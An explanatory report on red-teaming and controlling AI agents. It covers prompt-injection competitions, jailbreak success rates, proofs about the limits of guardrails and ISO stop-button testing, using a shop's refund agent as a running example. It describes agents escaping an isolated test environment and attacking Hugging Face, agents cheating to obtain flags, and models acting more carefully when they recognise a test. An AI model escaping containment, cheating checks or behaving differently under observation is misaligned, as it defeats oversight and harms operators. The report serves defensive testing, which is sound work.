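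Finally, the testers write the report. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend recording at least the threat model, the objective, the attack's route into the system, the behaviour it induced, the number of trials, the success rate, the impact and a remedy. The minimum record also includes conditions such as the model version and the inputs, so that someone else can repeat the test, including after a repair. The shop's report needs one entry for the model, which requested forbidden payments in 3% of attempts, and another for the missing check in the payment service.

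### What a success rate can hide

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden outcome. In the shop's test, the model requested a payment in 3% of attempts, and a payment was actually made in 0.6%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.6%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 45% chance of being paid at least once.

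Attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn and some emails work far better than others. Suppose a single email caused 18 of the 30 forbidden requests in 25 trials. The average is still 3%, but anyone who finds that email has a 72% chance of succeeding on each attempt. A report should therefore give the result for the best attack as well as the average.

Test results also depend on the length of the exchange. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study by the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested models that companies offer only as a service, using both single messages and longer conversations. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so a buyer who saw only the single-message results could choose a model that holds up poorly against a persistent attacker.

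A success rate also counts every successful attack equally, regardless of the harm it causes. An odd but harmless reply to a customer is a minor failure. A wrong refund that staff can reclaim is more serious, and a payment to a stranger's account may be impossible to undo. If an update halves the number of successful attacks, but the remaining ones cause lost payments instead of odd replies, the success rate falls while the system becomes more dangerous.

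When a language model judges whether attacks succeeded, its mistakes can badly distort the reported success rate. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), an open-source framework for automated security tests, used such a judge for jailbreaks, and it was right in 92% of cases. Suppose a judge misclassifies 8% of successes and 8% of failures, and that ten of 1,000 attacks really succeed. It will recognise about nine of the ten successes but also count about 79 of the 990 failures as successes, so the reported rate will be 8.8% instead of 1%. If half the attacks succeeded, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the reported rate would be correct. A judge that is adequate for testing a weak system can therefore be nearly useless for testing one that resists most attacks.

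A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here that gives (8.84% − 8%) / 0.84 = 1%. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 7% and the tester assumed 8%, the formula would give a negative attack success rate. It is safer to check actions against a log wherever possible and have people reread every success the judge reports, along with a sample of the failures.

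### People, programs and both together

Human testers can understand what a system is for and invent attacks that fit it. A person who has worked in a shop might think of refusing a delivery to get a refund. However, a few skilled people often find most of the important flaws. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 464 participants. Four of them each supplied all the attacks in one of the five main groups of widely reusable attacks, so the models might have looked safer if those four had not taken part.

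Attack programs can repeat an attack thousands of times and run again after every update. Lempinen and colleagues ran 25 automated test cases against nine recent models and found all nine vulnerable to some degree. The weakness of attack programs is a lack of variety. Kurakin and colleagues note that small attacker models trained by trial and error tend to produce similar attacks, so many attempts may test only a few kinds of attack. Training a model against one attack program may also mostly teach it to resist that program. To check for this, OpenAI used an attacker that had not created training data as the source of half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

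The UK AI Security Institute combines human and automated testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team using software to send thousands of prompts after a model had refused. People choose the target and judge what matters.

The costs of competitions and automated attacks are hard to compare. Competitions spend little on prizes per successful attack because most participants earn little or nothing. One held in 2025 offered $171,800 in prizes and produced about 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 in prizes per success. That figure excludes the organisers' staff, the computing costs and the unpaid hours of everyone who failed. Once someone has built an automated attack, the main cost is computing time.

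### The public competitions on AI agents

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, held the 2025 competition from 8 March to 6 April. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models, across 44 simulated scenarios such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges assessed the attacks, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had little reason to appeal successes they were wrongly awarded, so the appeals probably corrected missed successes better than false ones.

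Participants succeeded against every model and elicited every type of forbidden behaviour. The organisers calculated an overall success rate of 12.7% per user session, while dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. Attacks through outside material that the agent read, such as a document or log, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a fraudulent refund, the rates were 36.8% for attacks through outside material and 4.2% for direct attacks.

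The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attacks the figure approached 100% for most models. These figures are for an attacker who starts with proven attacks, and someone starting from nothing would do worse, at least at first.

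Dziemian and colleagues ran a harder competition, which covered only attacks through outside material. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user in the final reply. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. The concealment requirement lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply. For a shop that would lose money whether or not the agent concealed the action, the 16% is the more relevant figure.

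The average success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also doesn't show how the successes were distributed across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios at least once, but they broke only 13. The model's weaknesses were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, although participants may also have spread their effort unevenly. An operator needs to know whether its own task resembles one of those 13.

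Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weaker ones too. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a weak model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with old attacks from weak models can therefore make it look almost invulnerable.

Participants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, a limit that a real attacker might not keep to. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

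### Safeguard tests of 2026 models

Later models resist known attacks much better than earlier ones. OpenAI's own safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), shows that 0.21% of automated indirect prompt injections succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77% for an earlier model, an 18-fold drop. OpenAI stopped using two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had made them too easy.

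Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. In a given scenario, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 0.21% came from different attacks and counts single attempts rather than groups of 15, so the two results are consistent. Astra did better than its predecessor in both tests. The 8.5% is closer to the real threat for the shop, because a thief who fails once can send another email.

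The UK AI Security Institute often measures resistance to jailbreaks by how long an expert needs to find one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of its red team, reported that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. The institute had broken every system it tested. Davies also found only a weak relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

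Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many forbidden requests. The jailbreak obtained prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks with tools. A May 2026 article in The Star reports that breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, possibly in the same test. Six hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a well-funded criminal group.

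By autumn 2026, human red teams rarely succeeded against some models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from Gray Swan's competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then tested seven models with an automated attacker that could adapt its attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, it had up to 320 attempts to make the model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's task. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

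| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Even the best model failed in about a third of the scenarios, and its failures more than doubled between 150 and 320 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues made the test harsher than normal use by switching off the protections that Google places around its Gemini models and by aiming mostly for harmless tool calls, which gave a model less reason to be suspicious. They chose harmless actions deliberately, because a model that refuses to delete files may have recognised the danger of deletion without recognising that the instruction came from an outsider. This difference matters for a refund agent, since a fraudulent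 refund looks exactly like the legitimate ones it makes all day.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. The table shows results with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of the three Flash models instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios, so a tester with only those weaker attackers would have reported a perfect score.

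## Can passing a test prove that a system is secure?

Passing a test can put a likely upper limit on how often attacks of the tested kind succeed. It can't show that every attack will fail unless the testers have tried every possible input, which is rare. The best-known mathematical proof offered for the stronger claim that every set of guardrails has a hole leaves out premises it needs.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

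Suppose the shop's testers attack the refund agent *n* times and never succeed. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers want to know how large *p* could be before this result would be surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean a chance below 5%. The limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

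After 3,000 failed attacks, the success rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a thief who makes 1,000 further independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. To show that the thief's chance is below 1%, the testers would need to show a success rate of no more than about one in 100,000, which takes some 300,000 attempts without a success. The 95% confidence describes the testing method, and means that if the true rate were above the upper limit, fewer than 5% of such test runs would have no successes.

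The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 emails and sent each one 100 times, they learned mostly about those 30 emails. When they estimate the risk from new emails, *n* is 30, so up to about a tenth of comparable emails could work every time.

The bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as the tested ones, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within that set. Naively applying the rule of three to the 15,000 failed attempts by one of Google DeepMind's weaker attackers on Gemini 4 Argon would put the success rate below 0.02%, so 150 attempts would break at most about 3% of scenarios, but the strongest attacker broke 13%. Another million attempts by the weak attackers would have tightened the bound, but it still would not have applied to the strongest one.

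In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) express the same problem as a minimum loss. If an adversary makes a share α of all uses, succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one email in 1,000 comes from a thief, half of the thieves' emails work, and each one that works costs the shop $190. The expected loss is then 9.5 cents per email, or $950 a day for a shop that receives 10,000 emails a day. The loss is the same even if the agent handles the other 999 emails perfectly and its average error looks tiny.

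### Why one exploit settles the question and a clean test does not

In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) trace the difficulty to the logical form of the claim. "This program has an exploit" is a Σ₁ statement, a claim that something exists, so one example that anyone can check is enough to establish it. "This program has no exploit" is a Π₁ statement, a claim about every possible input. If the inputs are unlimited, establishing it requires a proof, because no finite list of passed tests can cover them all.

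A red team that uses an attack program can therefore show that a system is insecure by finding an exploit, but failing to find one doesn't show that the system is secure, because an exploit may lie beyond the team's budget. A better attack program finds more of the exploits that exist within a given budget, but Kang and Kim prove that a team that has to judge arbitrary programs will always wrongly pass infinitely many flawed ones, whatever attack program it uses.

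They apply this to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated environment. According to OpenAI, the isolation had been tested and validated beforehand. The agents still chained several previously unknown vulnerabilities and escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The earlier tests may have been accurate about every route they covered.

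### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims a stronger limit in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). The paper adapts a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who had recast Gödel's incompleteness theorem in terms of program length. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026, after peer review.

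Vassilev's argument starts with a policy that determines which prompts an AI system blocks. The number of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Vassilev then introduces a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof. The checker accepts the statement only if it is true and the checker can verify the proof.

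The relevant statement about a blocked prompt *x* and a number *n* is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*". If *x* is the word "refund" repeated a million times, the statement is false for all but small *n*, since a one-line program can print it. A program that prints a million random letters usually has to contain most of them, so for such a prompt the statement is usually true for much larger *n*. For any *n*, only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.

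Vassilev then describes a short program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, which takes 20 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long. If the checker ever accepted a proof, this program would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts a proof, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

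Real systems accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so Vassilev adds a version for finite sets. If programs of *n* bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt, the statement is false, and the checker correctly never confirms it. If there is a blocked prompt that no such program can output, the short program leads to the same contradiction.

Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the result on 9 June 2026 and quoted him as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The trade press repeated this without qualification, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

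### What the theorem leaves out

The proof doesn't establish that conclusion. The checker cannot prove how long a program must be to print a certain prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need that information. Suppose the shop blocks every email that contains the word "refund". There are infinitely many such emails, and for a large enough *n* no checker can prove Vassilev's statement about any of them. The filter can still block them all by searching for the word.

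Vassilev also defines the prompts in the proof as ones that the policy already blocks, so no prompt that gets past the filter appears in the argument. The short program has to go through these prompts one by one, so it relies on some procedure that can list them. In the finite version, Vassilev counts one case as satisfying the theorem because the checker fails to confirm something false, but that failure is not a weakness in a checker.

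A filter that refuses everything would be impractical, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every possible guardrail has some prompt that evades it. The theorem applies to this filter because it blocks an infinite set of prompts, yet no prompt evades it.

In an older survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) describe Chaitin's result more narrowly, as a limit on what a formal system can prove about the complexity of strings beyond some length. They do conclude that the wider family of such theorems rules out 100% guarantees of security, but warn that some of the theorems carry implicit assumptions that limit their application.

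To reach the public conclusion, Vassilev would have to add at least two premises. First, the policy forbids something no program can always recognise, such as a harmful effect, rather than just whatever the filter blocks. Second, the filter never refuses a legitimate prompt. With both premises, the filter must let some forbidden prompts through. Whether these prompts do any harm depends on whether the model complies and whether the rest of the system carries out the action. Vassilev presents it as a strength that the proof assumes only that AI systems compute, but that assumption also holds for a filter that just looks for one word.

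The practical warning may still be right about today's systems. Better evidence for it comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had broken every system they tried.

### Results that state the trade-off directly

Amer and colleagues include both demands in their theorem. They call a policy decidable if some algorithm can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether an output is forbidden. If a model can produce every possible text, a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists if and only if the policy is decidable. The "only if" direction is simple, because a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm.

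When the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of exceptions, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. The owner can choose which mistakes to accept. A guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and one that passes everything permitted also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

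A policy is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether something complies with it, as with a list of banned phrases. A ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable, because a program can first run an arbitrary calculation and do the harm only if the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can predict for every calculation whether it will end.

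The theorem has exceptions that matter in practice. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect guard exists in principle as an enormous table, though there is no general method for constructing it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a guard whose average error in ordinary use is arbitrarily small. And a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. The shop's payment service does this when it refuses to pay more than $200. But if the harm lies in the wording of a reply to a customer, the monitor has to judge the text and faces the original difficulty again.

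*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. One of these programs searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe, but no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program while admitting no unsafe one.

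Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook cannot prove safe. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that is valid under the rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook never errs, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever and does no harm. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking program. Adding rules therefore leaves another safe program unproved, about as long as the enlarged rulebook's checking program.

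With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program for the full time and watching what it does. But any gatekeeper that answers much sooner than the time limit will be wrong about some program, because someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict.

Pérez-Acle's simulations show that a gatekeeper can do well on random programs and still fail against hostile ones. Of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for only eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none. Eight gatekeepers then each faced programs written to defeat them. The one that used the whole time limit was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, although several of them would have done very well on random tests.

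Defences that rewrite suspicious prompts before the model reads them have a different kind of limit. According to *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), such a defence can't do three things at once: leave safe prompts unchanged, turn similar prompts into similar rewrites, and make every output safe. A prompt on the border between safe and unsafe is very similar to safe prompts that the defence must leave unchanged, so the defence can't change the borderline prompt much either. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that refuses one prompt and passes a nearly identical one, because such a filter doesn't treat similar prompts similarly.

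*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. No general method can determine from a certificate for the present version whether the next version will still be safe. This doesn't rule out verifying a fixed system at one moment, but a developer who wants a lasting guarantee has to restrict how the system can change.

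Despite these results, engineers can still prove properties of a small, restricted component. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the verifier for eBPF, a format for small programs that extend the core of an operating system. The verifier accepts only programs that it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. The shop could similarly prove that its payment service never pays twice for the same order number. Kang and Kim caution that a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere. If the warehouse enters one order under two numbers, the service can pay twice without contradicting the proof.

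### Models that recognise a test or cheat in it

The statistics above also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may not be true of a model. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. A good result can therefore partly reflect how easily the model recognised the test.

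This can weaken the rule of three considerably. Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of the testers' emails, perhaps because the invented customers all have similar addresses, and is careful only with those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 failed attacks are evidence of its normal behaviour. The upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and at 1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The testers can't make this correction unless they know how often the agent recognised a test, and a model may not mention this in its written reasoning.

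The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by adapting real emails from past customers and mixing them into the agent's ordinary work, while blocking the resulting payments. Realistic tests are easier to build for a refund agent than for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

Cheating on a test can make a model look more capable than it is, whereas recognising the test can make it look safer than it is. Many hacking tests hide a short piece of secret text, called a flag, and count the task as solved when the agent submits it. According to Kang and Kim's summary of OpenAI's report, most agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack had already obtained their flag by cheating. A program that counted flags would have credited those agents with skills they hadn't shown. Testers need to read records of how the agent reached its result, because they can't tell from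 the score alone which error they have.

### Making attacks cost more than they yield

Vassilev proposes that red teams keep looking for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This practical response doesn't depend on the theorem, and NIST calls it a continuous-monitor-and-update model. Some companies already work this way in part. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, told Help Net Security that changes to models, prompts or agents should automatically trigger a set of attacks before release.

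Vassilev describes the aim as reaching a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and also as making attacks financially prohibitive. These aims differ because a thief stops when an attack no longer pays, but a government may accept a loss to get what it wants.

The shop can roughly estimate whether an attack would be profitable for the thief. Suppose finding a working email takes six hours of expert work at $150 an hour, or $900. The customer who hid the note in white letters received $1,710, so the attack would have been profitable. If the shop now limits each customer to $200 a day and staff notice the fraud within two days, a single account can yield at most $400. The thief would then lose money, even though the model is no harder to fool than before.

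That calculation changes if the thief opens ten accounts, or uses the same email against a hundred shops that rent the same model. Vassilev himself warns that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another soon after. The cost of finding an exploit should therefore be compared with its total yield across all the systems that share the weakness, which the developer can estimate better than any single shop.

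Neither Vassilev nor NIST gives a cost or threshold at which a developer could say the aim had been met. A lack of reported attacks would be poor evidence, since attackers could have given up or their attacks could have gone unnoticed. An unclaimed reward for a working attack is more informative, but only if skilled people have tried to win it. Operators can also stage an attack without warning their staff and measure how much money would have been stolen before someone stopped it.

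The most direct evidence that updates are making a system more secure would be the time independent testers need to find the next exploit after each update, given the access and tools of a real attacker. If successive exploits take them six hours, then twenty, then ninety, the updates are probably making attacks harder. If each takes six hours, the developer is blocking individual prompts without making the next exploit harder to find. The testers would also have to repeat the measurement when better attack programs appear, because these can reduce the time needed to attack a system that hasn't changed.

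## How is controllability defined and verified?

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification published in 2024, sets two conditions for an AI system to be controllable. The system must be able to show its state to a controller (the authorised person or other external agent who intervenes) well enough for the controller to act. It must also be able to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

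The shop's pause button did not meet the second condition, because it stopped new emails but not the refunds already in the queue. If the employee's screen showed "paused" while those refunds went out, the system also failed the first condition, because it misreported its state.

The controller has to be outside the part it controls. ISO/IEC therefore treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes intervention possible. An agent that stops paying refunds on its own is behaving well, but nothing outside it has controlled it. The controller can be a person or a program, such as a fraud monitor that pauses the agent when payments rise suddenly.

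### States, control points and transfers

A state is a stage of a system's operation, such as "reading an email" or "paused". ISO/IEC recommend choosing states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough to test and are visible to qualified staff, for example in a log. Each state should also have defined operations for entering it. They warn that a system built on deep learning may always have unidentified states, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance. The shop can avoid much of this problem by defining the agent's states through the payment queue and the payment service, which are ordinary software and can report their exact status.

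A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can intervene, such as a switch or a function. The refund agent's control points might be the pause button, a command that freezes the payment queue, the refund limit setting, and the access key for the payment service. The span of control is the set of control points that a controller can use for a particular purpose. To stop all payments, the employee needed both the button and the queue command, but she had only the button. Functions built for other purposes can also serve as controls. For example, setting the refund limit to $0 would stop new refunds.

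A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages it by releasing them. Together, the two steps form a transfer of control. For example, a supervisor who logs in to the control panel at six in the evening has engaged control, even if she changes nothing until midnight. The takeover can include a confirmation, without which the day supervisor might go home wrongly believing that someone else was watching.

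The cost of control covers the time, energy and other resources that an intervention uses, and its effects on the outside world. Pressing pause takes a second, but it may delay 300 legitimate refunds until morning. Staff who know this may hesitate to press it on suspicion alone. They might act earlier if they had a less disruptive control, such as one that pauses only refunds to new accounts.

### Safe states and states out of control

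A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. ISO/IEC counts every other state as unsafe, including uncertain ones. For example, if a payment service has sent a refund request to the bank and received no reply, the system is in an unsafe state, even if it later turns out that no money moved.

A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. A lost connection, a lack of computing resources or a security breach can cause this. For example, if the agent's server is too overloaded to process a stop command, nobody can stop a fraud that begins then, even if the agent's earlier refunds were correct.

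Working as specified is different from being safe. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that wrongly predicts that an applicant won't repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed to work as specified, but this alone doesn't put it in an unsafe state. That judgment depends on whose losses count, since the bank loses little but the applicant may lose a house. The opposite happened with the refunds for undelivered parcels, where the agent followed its instructions and the shop lost money. The agent would have passed a test based only on the specification, but would fail such a test for mistakenly referring a $20 refund to staff, which is harmless.

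### Verification and validation

Testers verify a system by checking it against its written requirements, and validate it by checking whether it serves its intended use. Suppose the shop's requirements said only that the agent must open no new emails after someone presses pause. A button that does this passes verification, but it fails validation because the staff wanted the payments to stop.

TS 8200 also provides for retrospective validation. In drug manufacturing, the term means judging a process already in use from the records of past batches. The shop could similarly compare the time of every real press of the pause button in the past year with the payment log. There may be only a dozen cases, but they come from moments when staff needed the button.

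ISO/IEC distinguish functional from non-functional testing of controllability. In software testing generally, functional tests check what a system does, and non-functional tests check how well it does it. A functional test of the pause button would check whether refunds stop. Non-functional tests would check how quickly they stop, and whether the button still works when the server is overloaded or the network connection drops. Non-functional tests also cover security. A controller is by definition authorised, so an email containing the words "resume payments" must not restart the agent.

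### A stop test with 500 commands

A finite state machine models a system as a limited number of states with rules for moving between them. The table describes the refund agent this way. In normal operation, the agent moves from idle to reading when an email arrives, and to queued when it requests a refund. The payment service then sends the waiting refunds to the bank one by one until the queue is empty.

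| State | What is happening | What a stop command should do |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | No email is open, and no refund is waiting or on its way | Keep the agent from opening emails |
| Reading | An email is open, and no refund is waiting or on its way | Return the email to the inbox |
| Queued | At least one refund is waiting, whatever else is happening | Freeze the queue |
| Sending | A refund is on its way to the bank, and none is waiting | Let the payment finish and record the result |
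| Paused | No email is open, no refund can go out, and the log shows which refunds the bank has paid | Change nothing |

A stop command should move the system from any other state to the paused state, which is the safe state. In the sending state, a command that interrupts a payment could leave a refund marked as unpaid after the bank has paid it. Engineers prevent this by making the payment atomic, which guarantees that the system performs it either completely or not at all.

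If a stop fails, the payment service should refuse all payments until someone has confirmed that the agent has stopped. ISO/IEC describe how a system that fails to reach its target state can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. That is reasonable for many transitions, but an agent that returned to the queued state after a failed stop would keep making payments.

Suppose testers now take a copy of the system with the original, faulty button and have a program press it at 500 random moments. They count a command as obeyed if the system reaches the paused state within ten seconds. They also record every refund that the payment service makes after the command, and count refunds to a bank account as irreversible and refunds in store credit as reversible. A false report is a screen that shows "paused" while a refund can still go out. To detect these, the testers compare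 the screen with the payment service's own log. The results, invented for this example, might look like this:

| State when the command arrived | Commands | Obeyed | Longest time to a safe state | Refunds paid afterwards | Irreversible refunds | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 300 | 300 | 1 second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 140 | 136 | 12 minutes | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Sending | 5 | 5 | 4 seconds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
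| Queued | 55 | 0 | 3 hours | 130 | 113 | 55 |
| All | 500 | 441 | 3 hours | 139 | 121 | 64 |

The system carried out 88% of the commands, and in most runs it took no more than a second. But it carried out none of the 55 commands that arrived while refunds were waiting. The overall rate hides this because the commands were sent at random times and the agent is idle 60% of the time. An employee who has just noticed odd payments is likely to press the button while refunds are waiting, so the shop would see a rate closer to 0% than to 88%.

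The four failures in the reading state have a different cause. In those runs, the model had already requested a refund when the command arrived, and the request reached the queue a moment after the pause. Freezing only the refunds already in the queue would miss these requests, so the payment service also has to reject any that arrive later.

Random timing also meant that only five commands arrived in the sending state. If a repaired button passed all 500 tests, its overall failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. In the sending state, where it would have passed only five tests, the failure rate could be as high as about 45%, so the testers should send a few hundred more commands in that state.

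A stop command cannot recover money that has already been sent. ISO/IEC advise careful attention to irreversible side effects, especially in fields such as manufacturing. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI agent that writes software, notes that no local control can reverse an external action such as a sent message, so it recommends a gate before such actions instead of monitoring alone. At the shop, a gate could hold every refund for ten minutes before it goes to the bank, giving staff time to cancel it.

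### Handing control to someone who is not ready

A stop test does not cover the person who has to deal with the paused system. ISO/IEC note that a transfer of control can involve uncertainty both in the AI system and in the person or program taking over. For a human controller, the worst case is having to take over without warning in the middle of other work.

To test this, the shop could ask twelve employees to each take over from the agent twice. In one handover, they get ten minutes' notice and a short summary. In the other, the alert arrives while they are on the phone to a customer. Half do the unprepared handover first, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Each time, the agent hands over five refunds. The bank has paid two, one is on its way and two are waiting. The testers record when the employee accepts control, when she can correctly state what has happened to each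 refund, and any wrong payments she makes in the meantime.

Suppose all the employees click "accept" within 30 seconds in both conditions. Prepared employees typically understand the situation after one minute and unprepared ones after seven. Five of the twelve unprepared employees pay a refund that the customer has already received. A log that recorded only the clicks would show 24 successful handovers. The remedy is to keep payments frozen until the employee has confirmed the status of each refund, although this makes control more burdensome.

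ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the driver's timely reactions, with classes from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that these classes presuppose an attentive driver and cannot apply directly to highly automated vehicles. They propose assessing the vehicle's own ability to fall back to a safe condition and how well other road users can anticipate its behaviour. The refund agent could similarly pause itself if nobody accepts control within a minute.

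Handing control back to the agent can also fail. While the agent is paused, an employee may pay some pending refunds by hand. If the agent resumes with its old list, it will pay them again. The test should therefore restart the agent after manual work and check for duplicate payments.

### Controllability in control theory

Controllability has a different meaning in control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. There, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. By the Kalman rank condition, a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, where x lists the n numbers that describe the state and u lists the inputs.

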